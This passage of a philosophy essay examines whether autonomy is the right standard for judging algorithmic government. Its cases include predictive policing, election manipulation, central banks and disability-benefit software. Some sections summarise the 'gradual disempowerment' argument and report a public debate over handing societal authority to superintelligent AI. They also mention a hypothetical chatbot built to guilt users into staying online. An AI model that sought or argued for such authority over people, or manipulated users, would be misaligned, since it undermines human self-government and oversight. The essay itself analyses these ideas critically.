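His least realistic assumption is that the algorithms are independent of their makers. Companies own today's most capable AI systems and can retrain them. If a government ran on such a system, some people would have power over others, and Estlund's argument would apply again.

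### Evidence and consent

A government's power is legitimate if the government is justified in using it to coerce people. In *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, a chapter of their book *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham adapt the philosopher Fabienne Peter's theory of legitimacy. A policy can be legitimate because it is good and people have sound reasons to believe so, because citizens chose it democratically, or through a combination of the two. The better the evidence for a policy, the less democratic support it needs. Democratic choice is not always enough, because a majority may choose something extremely harmful. But evidence is rarely strong enough to show which policy is best.

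Peter adds an "access constraint", under which a policy's being good makes it legitimate only if people can have justified beliefs about it. Legitimacy therefore depends on autonomy whether it comes from evidence or consent, because citizens have to judge the policy for themselves or decide for themselves whether to accept it.

Rubel and colleagues apply this to PredPol, a program launched in 2011 that predicts where crimes will happen and marks the places with red boxes on a map. When police in Santa Cruz, California, tested it that July, burglaries were 27 per cent lower than in the previous July. This is weak evidence that the program works, because crime in a single city can fall for many reasons. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a similar system and found no statistically significant effect on crime overall.

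Police also used the program for things that the evidence didn't cover. In several cities, officers stayed inside the red boxes, questioned people there and looked for unreported drug use, which slowed their response to emergencies. The Los Angeles police sent helicopters to boxes 500 feet across, although a criminologist said that criminals would come back once the helicopters left. Rubel and colleagues object to treating evidence that PredPol could help prevent burglaries as evidence about these other uses, because this kept citizens from properly assessing what the police were doing. COMPAS raises the same problem because judges used it for sentencing, although Northpointe hadn't designed it for that purpose.

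This problem differs from the one that worries Danaher. A city could publish PredPol's entire formula and still mislead people about the helicopters. If it instead used a program that nobody understands in randomly chosen districts, and published the crime figures for every district, residents would have good reason to believe or doubt that the program worked. Danaher's requirement therefore seems too strict when people agree on the aim and can measure the result. It is more plausible when they disagree about the aim, because a trial can show how many burglaries were prevented but can't show how many searches of innocent people are worth accepting to prevent one.

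Software can also damage the process by which citizens give consent. Before the 2016 US election, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used data from a personality app to target political messages. About 270,000 people had downloaded the app, but it also collected data from their Facebook friends, perhaps 87 million people in all. In a separate campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency created fake groups such as Blacktivist and Stop All Immigrants, and real people joined them. Rubel and colleagues argue that members would probably feel alienated from their support for these groups if they learned that Russian agents had built them to enrage people like them. Their support would then fail Christman's test of authenticity.

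Rubel and colleagues are probably right about people's loyalty to the groups, but someone who already opposed police violence would not necessarily give up that view after learning who ran Blacktivist. The campaigns' effect on votes is also unclear. The researcher who supplied Cambridge Analytica's data said the company had tried to sell "magic". Rubel and colleagues conclude only that such campaigns make it harder for citizens to do their part in legitimating their governments, not that the resulting governments were illegitimate. Still, a government can't defend its use of algorithms by saying that voters authorised them if other algorithms were used to manipulate voters into doing so.

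### What citizens accept from central banks

Citizens already accept decisions that they don't understand. Few British voters could explain how the Bank of England chooses its interest rate, though the rate affects what millions of them pay for their mortgages. Parliament gave the bank this power in 1998, and hardly anyone thinks that its rate changes make Britain less democratic. If voters may authorise a committee of economists, perhaps they may authorise an algorithm that does the job better. Raz's account of authority as a service also supports this view.

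This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks all citizens must understand every public decision, but Rubel and colleagues don't think that. They expect almost everyone to have a view on matters such as fair representation and basic rights, but leave other responsibilities to people with the relevant experience or expertise.

The comparison depends on the conditions that Britain attached to the bank's power. The elected government sets the inflation target, and named people vote on the rate and publish minutes of their discussions. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. Parliament can change the law, and many other economists could take over.

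An algorithm could meet several of these conditions. Parliament could set its target, publish its record and switch it off. The hardest condition would be letting outsiders dispute its reasons. The bank's reasoning is obscure to most voters, but economists and journalists can follow it and tell everyone else when it looks wrong. If no expert could follow the algorithm, voters would have to rely on its record alone, and a bad interest-rate policy can take years to show up in inflation. An AI system could write minutes too, but they would be useful only if they described what had determined the decision.

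A central bank also has a narrow job. Voters who dislike its decisions can elect a government that taxes and spends differently. They would have fewer ways to respond if similar bodies also set taxes, wrote the criminal law and advised one another.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society even if no AI system tried to seize it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that badly mistreats its people risks strikes, lost revenue or an army that refuses to fire on a crowd.

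If AI does this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to care about people's interests. Each replacement may make sense for whoever makes it, and competitors will feel pressure to follow. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in another. For example, companies that earn most of their money without employees could use it to lobby for laws that suit them, while AI-produced media persuade voters that the laws are fair. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose so much influence that they couldn't get it back.

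The argument identifies a gap in the comparison with central banks. A bank run by economists depends on a society that still needs its citizens, so voters' power to dismiss the bank rests on more than the law. But being needed has never guaranteed self-government. Medieval lords needed their peasants' labour and still gave them little say in the law. People can also keep political influence after losing their economic role. Pensioners have plenty of influence in many democracies, although they live among workers who expect to retire themselves.

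People could respond to the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Governments could tax automated production and distribute the proceeds, and citizens could use AI to understand legislation and organise against it. They would have to act while they still had enough influence to succeed, and it might be hard to tell when they were close to losing it.

### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies argued in public about these questions in November 2026. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios news article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus. They believed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so it is hard to tell how many employees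 agree.

She describes an argument, close to Raz's, that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters. Its supporters point to self-driving cars and argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, objected that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". But a society that rules itself because God told it to is heteronomous by Castoriadis's definition.

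Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) quotes him as saying that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Amodei opposes letting AI govern society, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Amanda Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) adds that Axios stood by its report.

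Amodei's earlier remarks support both sides. In February he told the New York Times that people will want AI to take over decisions when lives or safety are at stake. But Mills also quotes him as saying that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. An essay Amodei wrote in 2024 is harder to reconcile with his distinction, because it considers letting AI systems decide who gets what, which is a large part of governing. He described, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values.

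Everyone involved had something to gain. Wang and Altman compete with Anthropic, which had gone public the week before. Altman's and Amodei's stated positions are also closer than they appear in headlines. Both say that people should stay in control, while both their companies sell software that does more and more work without people.

### When the tasks add up

Amodei's distinction works well for a single car. The passenger chooses the destination and can see whether she has arrived, so the car is completing her task. But if one company's software drove most of the cars in a city, how fast it passed schools and how much room it left cyclists would affect the streets more than many traffic laws do. The company would in effect be regulating traffic, though nobody had decided that it should and each passenger had only asked for a ride.

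Giving different tasks to machines can also have a cumulative effect. Suppose a finance minister uses one AI system to forecast tax revenue, another to summarise the public's responses to a consultation, and a third to draft the budget. Drafting a budget involves decisions as well as writing, such as choosing between hospitals and roads. The minister can reject the draft, but she would be relying on the forecast and the summary to judge it. If she also received 400 other recommendations a week and had 20 hours to consider them, she could spend three minutes on each.

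Kapelner's imaginary society comes to be ruled by algorithms by handing over one task after another, without voting to abolish democracy. Small delegations can become hard for a government to reverse, as they can for an individual. The minister could stop using any one of her three systems and rely on the other two for a while, but to stop using all three she would need officials who still knew how to forecast revenue and write a budget.

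Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. Parliaments and elections could continue as before, but representatives couldn't judge what they had approved. Voters couldn't judge it either, so they might not even notice a reason to dismiss their representatives.

Amodei accepts that automating some tasks could reduce people's control. He wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build more powerful AI, because AI's abilities might otherwise grow faster than people could control or adapt to. Yet building an AI system consists largely of writing and testing software, which is one of his examples of a task that AI may complete. He treats AI development differently because automating it could weaken people's control over everything else. The same reason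 applies to the minister's forecasts and to any other work that people rely on to check what machines are doing.

A legislature could therefore review all of a government's automated systems together, rather than approving them one at a time, and pay some officials to practise doing the work without the machines. This would be expensive, and the officials would often do the work worse than the machines do. Voters might reasonably decide that it was worth the money for budget decisions but not for parking permits.

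## Is autonomy the right standard for judging automated decisions?

Autonomy is the right standard for some complaints about automated decisions, but it doesn't settle all of them. People who use it need to say which kind of autonomy they mean. A government that pays officials to practise work that machines do better is spending money on self-government. Some critics doubt this is worth paying for, because they think the idea of autonomy is confused or that nobody is autonomous. Others think heteronomy is sometimes good.

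### Is it still Kant's idea?

Kant argued that autonomy is the basis of human dignity, which gave the word much of its prestige. Onora O'Neill argues that most people who now appeal to autonomy mean something else. In *Autonomy: The Emperor's New Clothes* (2003), she points out that Kant ascribed autonomy to principles of action that everyone could adopt, not to individual selves or ways of choosing. She concludes that modern ideas of autonomy may lack the support people claim from Kant.

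Suppose a company argues that dignity depends on autonomy, that its app increases users' autonomy by offering more settings, and that the app therefore respects their dignity. The conclusion doesn't follow, because "autonomy" means a capacity to act on moral law in the first step and a wider choice of settings in the second.

In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, O'Neill (2002) says that medical ethicists usually use "autonomy" to mean independence. She thinks this idea owes at least as much to psychology after the Second World War as to Kant or Mill. Researchers wanted to know why some people had resisted evil while others had conformed. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, for example, some volunteers gave what they believed were painful electric shocks just because someone told them to. Independence is admirable in such cases, but not always. One of O'Neill's students joined a group of men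 in running naked across Broadway and said this finally proved she was autonomous. The student had certainly defied convention, but O'Neill wonders whether she was following the men.

O'Neill also discusses a suspicion among sociologists that "patient autonomy" is only a right to refuse. Doctors decide which treatments to offer, and the patient can accept one or go without. This right protects people from forced treatment, but using it doesn't require much capacity for reflection, and it can shift the blame for a bad result onto the patient. Someone who has to accept a company's terms before she can use its app is in a similar position.

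*Kant's Conception of Personal Autonomy* offers the best reply about Kant by distinguishing having an autonomous will from willing autonomously. Every rational being has an autonomous will, but people will autonomously only when they put respect for everyone's dignity before their own wishes. Suppose a man wants to paint a landscape. The wish may come from his tastes and upbringing, but he can still pursue it autonomously if he would give it up whenever it conflicted with that respect. His goal also gives other people a reason to help him, perhaps by buying him a canvas, but not a reason to paint landscapes themselves. Reath likewise thinks that Kant saw autonomy primarily as a feature of persons.

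On this reading, Kant allows for personal projects, but his view still differs from the modern one. A swindler who wholeheartedly endorses his greed could be autonomous on Frankfurt's account, but not on Kant's. Modern theorists therefore need their own reasons for respecting people's choices, such as Mill's view that people usually know best how to pursue what they value.

O'Neill prefers to keep Kant's idea, which she calls principled autonomy, and use consent procedures only to prevent coercion and deception. An advantage of this approach for judging software is that nobody has to discover a user's true values. A company that deceives customers whenever doing so is profitable is acting on a principle that fails Kant's test, as the false promise does. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts O'Neill's criticism of medical ethics but argues that principled autonomy can't explain why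 coercion is wrong. It proposes instead that we respect people as ends in themselves and let them make certain kinds of decisions. This proposal is more useful for judging automated decisions because it addresses who should decide as well as whether anyone lied or made threats.

### Selves that other people helped to make

Another objection is that nobody governs herself as theories of autonomy imagine. Early feminist critics thought these theories took the "self-made man" as their ideal and ignored the relationships that shape everyone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains, this puts women at a disadvantage if society expects them to value relationships but expects autonomous people to do without relationships. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar sorted these criticisms into five kinds in 2000 and helped develop relational autonomy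 as an alternative.

Causal relational theories hold that parents, teachers and friends help people become autonomous, and that oppression can prevent this. Constitutive theories treat certain social conditions as part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana's theory is constitutive because it requires people to have actual power over the choices that direct their lives, which a slave lacks however he feels about his situation.

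The difference matters for people who are content to obey. The philosopher Thomas Hill describes a wife who wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and thinks her interests matter less than his. She seems to endorse this wholeheartedly, so she appears to be autonomous on Frankfurt's account. Oshana would ask whether she could live differently if she wanted to. One could ask the same about a courier who is happy to do whatever an app tells her. If she would lose her home by refusing, her contentment doesn't show that she governs her working life.

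Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, objects that constitutive theories can hurt the people they are meant to help. Respect for autonomy normally protects people from paternalism, or interference for their own good. If oppression deprives people of autonomy, they lose this protection when they most need it. Khader discusses a community in which women veil themselves partly because they depend on income from a shrine, which attracts visitors because the women look pure. The women know that they would be poorer if an outsider closed the shrine to free them, but the outsider may not realize this.

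A welfare agency could make the same mistake by reasoning that poverty has already deprived claimants of autonomy, so its software may as well control how they spend their benefits. Mackenzie, in *Relational autonomy*, suggests avoiding this mistake by analysing autonomy as having several dimensions. In her work, these are self-determination (having freedom and opportunities), self-governance (acting on one's own values) and self-authorisation (regarding oneself as entitled to decide). A claimant may have few opportunities and still know what she values. Her poverty is then a reason to give her more options, not to let a program choose for her.

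### Ubuntu and other traditions

In the southern African tradition of Ubuntu, "a person is a person through others". *From Rationality to Relationality* (Mhlambi, 2020) argues that the harms of automated decision systems are violations of this relational personhood. *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (Mhlambi and Tiribelli, 2023) adds that the principle of autonomy in AI ethics expresses a mainly Western, liberal idea of rational self-determination, and therefore misses harms connected with the legacy of colonialism. *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance* (Tiribelli, 2026) similarly criticizes the neglect of Indigenous ideas of personhood.

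These ideas don't always change people's conclusions. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) found that writers on AI often affirm Ubuntu's values without working out what follows from them. But the ideas do change conclusions about consent to data collection. The liberal model treats privacy as each person's right to control her own data, so a company may collect it once she agrees. Yet one person's consent can expose many others, as Cambridge Analytica showed, and those people then have a claim to share in the decision.

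Ubuntu can also make a difference in medicine. *Beyond the Algorithm* describes software that correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends a well-tested treatment, but ignores her family obligations, her religion and whether she can keep up the treatment. By Ubuntu's standard, the recommendation also has to support the relationships that make care possible. A defender of personal autonomy could agree with most of this, since the patient herself may care about her family and religion. The two standards differ more when she and her family disagree, for example if she wants to hide her diagnosis from the brothers paying for her treatment. Respect for her autonomy favours keeping the secret, while an ethic of harmony gives her doctor a reason to urge her to tell them.

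Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, doubts that Ubuntu is clear enough to guide the design or regulation of AI. Values such as solidarity are broad and not distinctively African, and nobody has explained how a developer would build "a person is a person through others" into a product. Ubuntu also doesn't represent the whole continent. South Africa mentioned it in its 1993 interim constitution but left it out of the current one. Yilma examined the AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and found ideas associated with Ubuntu only in Benin's, which doesn't name it.

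This is a good reason not to present Ubuntu as Africa's single view of AI. It is a weaker objection to Ubuntu as ethics, because an idea may be right even if governments ignore it. Defenders of autonomy also can't easily criticize Ubuntu as vague, because autonomy is a vague concept too.

### Notebooks, scans and feeds

Some philosophers doubt there is a clear boundary between a person and her tools. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address that other people would recall from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it serves the same function as other people's memory. If they are right, a decision doesn't become heteronomous just because part of the thinking happens outside someone's head.

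The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technology also shapes which decisions people face. An ultrasound scan can reveal that a fetus may have a serious condition, and the parents then have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. The decision is still theirs, but the scan makes them responsible for something that earlier parents could only wait to find out, and refusing the scan is also a choice.

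Cavalli's May 2026 essay *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* quotes Castoriadis, who called the idea of a self outside all external influence "a philosophical fantasy". Cavalli thinks autonomy is a process involving the brain, the body and their surroundings, and that it varies between 0 (complete determination by other things) and 1 (self-determination).

Cavalli's evidence includes an experiment at Lund University in which people chose a photograph of the face they found most attractive and researchers then handed them a different photograph. Most didn't notice, and explained a choice they had never made. This result challenges Christman's test of authenticity, because people can sincerely invent their reasons. But a quick choice between photographs is weak evidence about values someone has lived by for years. Christman also requires reflection over a long period, which the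 experiment didn't test.

The general reply is that self-government doesn't require freedom from influence. Christman's medical student can recognise her ambition as her own even though her parents encouraged it. The idea of the extended mind may even strengthen some complaints about violations of autonomy. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, anyone who secretly rewrites it is interfering with his thinking as well as his property. A company would be doing much the same if it secretly changed an automated assistant that someone relied on for her memory.

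Cavalli wants to keep the rights that earlier ideas of autonomy inspired, and calls informed consent, legal responsibility and freedom of conscience "achievements to be defended". He also wants to protect the surroundings in which people think. For example, people would keep the mentally demanding tasks that help them grow, and software would take over easier ones. If a technology might seriously damage people's agency, the company deploying it would have to show that it was safe.

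These proposals still depend on some idea of a person's own values. Cavalli wants to ensure that the environments in which people think and choose are not "systematically engineered against them". A feed that shows someone more guitar lessons helps her if she wants to learn the guitar, but works against her if she is trying to stop buying guitars. Designers can't tell whether it helps her without knowing what she would want on reflection. Cavalli has therefore identified more possible sources of threats to authenticity, but he hasn't replaced authenticity as a standard.

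### Levinas and the demands of other people

The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas (1906–1995) thought Western philosophy had valued autonomy too highly. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), he argued that obligation begins in meeting another person's "face", his term for the way that person, being vulnerable, makes a demand on us. The demand binds us whether or not we agree to it or derive it from a principle. It comes from outside us, so ethics starts with a kind of heteronomy. But this heteronomy isn't slavery, because the other person makes the demand from a position of weakness.

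Suppose a woman with an eviction notice reaches a benefits office just as it is closing. Kant would say that the clerk should help her because he could will that everyone help people in need, not because he pities her. Levinas would say that the clerk is already responsible for her, before he consults any law. Levinas's view suggests an objection to automation that has little to do with the woman's autonomy, which is that nobody has to face her if software decides her claim from a file.

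A Kantian can reply that the clerk still has to judge which demands are genuine, because someone who gave in to every appeal would be controlled by whoever appealed most skilfully. Swindlers can look vulnerable, and a company could design a companion chatbot that sounds hurt whenever its user tries to log off.

Levinas also recognised that there is always a third person. The clerk has obligations to everyone else in the queue, and to people too ill to come to the office. The clerk has to compare their claims, which is why Levinas thought people need justice, laws and institutions. Those institutions might include a program that compares claims more evenly than a clerk can. Levinas's view therefore supports keeping someone available to meet claimants, but not letting that person decide every case by sympathy.

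Levinas's account of obligation doesn't show that being governed by others is generally good. The woman's need may oblige the clerk to stay late, but it doesn't entitle her to run his life. Levinas was explaining where obligations come from, whereas most complaints about automated decisions concern who controls what. A person can be responsible for others without having chosen to be, and still object when a company manipulates her.

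### A word with too many meanings

Gerald Dworkin, who helped develop the standard model of autonomy, found that other writers had equated autonomy with about a dozen things, including liberty, dignity, self-knowledge and freedom from obligation. He thought they agreed only that autonomy is a feature of persons and is desirable, though O'Neill doubts that they agree even on that.

Prunkl (2023) argues in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* that the same confusion affects policy. The European Commission's expert group takes respect for autonomy to rule out unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation. Floridi and Cowls emphasise people's power to make decisions, and another European document calls for control over autonomous systems and knowledge about them. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics doesn't define autonomy. These differences matter in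 practice because a rule against manipulating voters doesn't give passengers control over a driverless car.

Prunkl's remedy is to separate authenticity from agency. Authenticity means that people's beliefs, values and motives are their own, and manipulation and deception threaten it. Agency means that people can act on those values and have meaningful options. Surveillance can threaten agency, as can a biased program that denies someone health care. Prunkl therefore asks whether an AI system distorts someone's beliefs, motives or decisions without justification, and whether it limits basic liberties or opportunities or stops people from carrying out important life decisions.

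Prunkl's questions make disagreements easier to locate but don't resolve them, because someone still has to decide which influences are unwarranted and which opportunities are essential. She accepts this and proposes involving the people affected. To find out whether a system manipulates its users, for example, researchers would have to let users reflect on their decisions and then ask whether they endorse those decisions, rather than only watching what they do.

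There is no accepted measure of how much a system supports or damages autonomy. Tests of AI assistants can score behaviour such as asking clarifying questions, but not whether users govern themselves. This problem is less serious than it sounds, because fairness has many measures that are useful even though they conflict, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Several imperfect measures of autonomy could also be useful if people said which aspect each one captured.

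### A benefits system that nobody can challenge

There are also rival standards to autonomy, and an imaginary case shows how they differ. A government uses a program to decide 100,000 claims for disability benefit a year. The program gets 97,000 right, and its mistakes fall evenly on different groups. Every claimant receives a clear explanation of which facts counted and what would have changed the result. But each decision stands for two years, and claimants cannot challenge it.

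Grace needs four hospital visits on her record to qualify. She has had four, but the hospital recorded only three. She can see from the explanation exactly what went wrong, but she can do nothing about it.

This system is statistically fair, because its mistakes don't burden one group more than another, but its procedure is unfair, because it doesn't give people the chance to put their side of the case that courts have long held they should have. A minister who called the system fair would have to explain why only the statistics matter.

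Appeals are justified on welfare grounds if they would make people better off. Suppose reviewers would reverse 1,400 wrong decisions and 600 right ones. The number of mistakes would fall from 3,000 to 2,200 (3,000 − 1,400 + 600), which might well justify the cost. If they would instead reverse 800 wrong decisions and 1,200 right ones, mistakes would rise to 3,400 (3,000 − 800 + 1,200). Appeals would then be hard to justify on welfare grounds, unless people gained enough from the hearing itself.

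Non-domination gives a different reason to object. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in her life, even if they never use it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree. On this view, any unchecked power over claimants is a bigger problem than the mistake in Grace's file. If the minister could change the program's rules tomorrow without having to justify it to anyone, even claimants who got their money would be at his mercy. Appeals, independent courts and public audits are among the checks on this power.

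An assessment based on autonomy can start with Prunkl's questions. The program doesn't distort anyone's values, so authenticity isn't at issue, but it damages Grace's agency because without the benefit she can't afford the transport she needs to attend college. Claimants whose cases it decides correctly keep the options they are entitled to, and the explanations help them plan. However, all the claimants are able to give reasons, and the system provides no way for them to do so. That affects their autonomy as a right even when they lose no money.

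Grace has a strong complaint under the test of reasonable endorsement, because checking one hospital record would cost little and hardly burden anyone. She would have a weaker claim to a full rehearing if reviewers made more mistakes than they corrected. The government could therefore let claimants correct facts in their files without letting reviewers replace the program's assessment with their own. This would help Grace even if general appeals did more harm than good.

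The standards of autonomy and non-domination usually rule out the same systems, but not always. Suppose parliament locked the program so that no minister, judge or company could alter it. Nobody would then have continuing power over Grace through the program, which would answer much of Pettit's objection. But she would be worse off by the standard of autonomy, because nothing she or her fellow citizens said could change the rules. This is close to Kapelner's objection to government by algorithms. Non-domination applies more directly when one person has unchecked power over another, but autonomy better explains what is wrong when nobody is in charge.

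### What does self-government cost?

A defender of welfare might object that protecting autonomy can leave people worse off. The American philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* that people reason badly in predictable ways, and that governments should sometimes stop them from making harmful choices. Her argument gets stronger as machines improve. Suppose that 10,000 patients need one of two treatments. If a program chooses for all of them, 300 die, but if they choose for themselves after seeing its advice, 340 die.

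Some of these deaths may be avoidable. Patients who care most about survival can ask the program to choose for them, which is delegation rather than a loss of autonomy. If half the patients did so, and they were typical of the whole group, the number of lives lost would fall to 20. Some of the remaining deaths might result from choices that weren't mistakes. A singer might accept a higher risk of dying to avoid a treatment that would destroy her voice. A program that counted only survival would accurately identify the treatment most likely to keep her alive, but survival alone wouldn't decide her choice.

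Many of the potential gains from automated decisions don't require any sacrifice of personal autonomy. When software outperforms a judge or a benefits clerk, it replaces an official's decision about someone else. The defendants in Kentucky didn't gain any control over their own lives when judges overrode recommendations to release them. There may be other reasons to keep an official in charge, but the people harmed by the official's mistakes don't become more self-governing as a result.

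The hard cases are those in which a person wants to decide for herself but will probably decide badly. Mill thought that governing oneself is "one of the elements of well-being", so losing it leaves a person worse off in one respect even when the results are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related argument that people carry on with their plans partly because they made them, which makes sense only if a decision gains some value from the person having reflected and made it. The argument isn't conclusive, because a gambler may be just as attached to lottery numbers he picked himself, though the value of his ticket depends only on whether it wins. A woman who finds that her parents secretly arranged her marriage, however, may feel that she has lost something, even if she is happy and would have chosen the same man.

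The value of choosing for oneself has limits. Few people would accept a much greater risk of death to choose their own dose of an antibiotic, but many would accept a less successful career if they could choose it themselves. The case for letting a machine overrule someone is therefore stronger when that person cares only about the result than when they also value making the choice.

Another difficulty is that some people decide much better than others. If autonomy is valuable because people reflect well, those who reflect badly might seem to deserve less protection. An insurer could then test its customers' judgement and let only the high scorers refuse its program's advice. The usual answer is that everyone above the low threshold for autonomy has the same right to decide. Overruling someone above it may still be justified if the danger is great enough, but doing so shows her less respect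 than letting her make her own mistakes.
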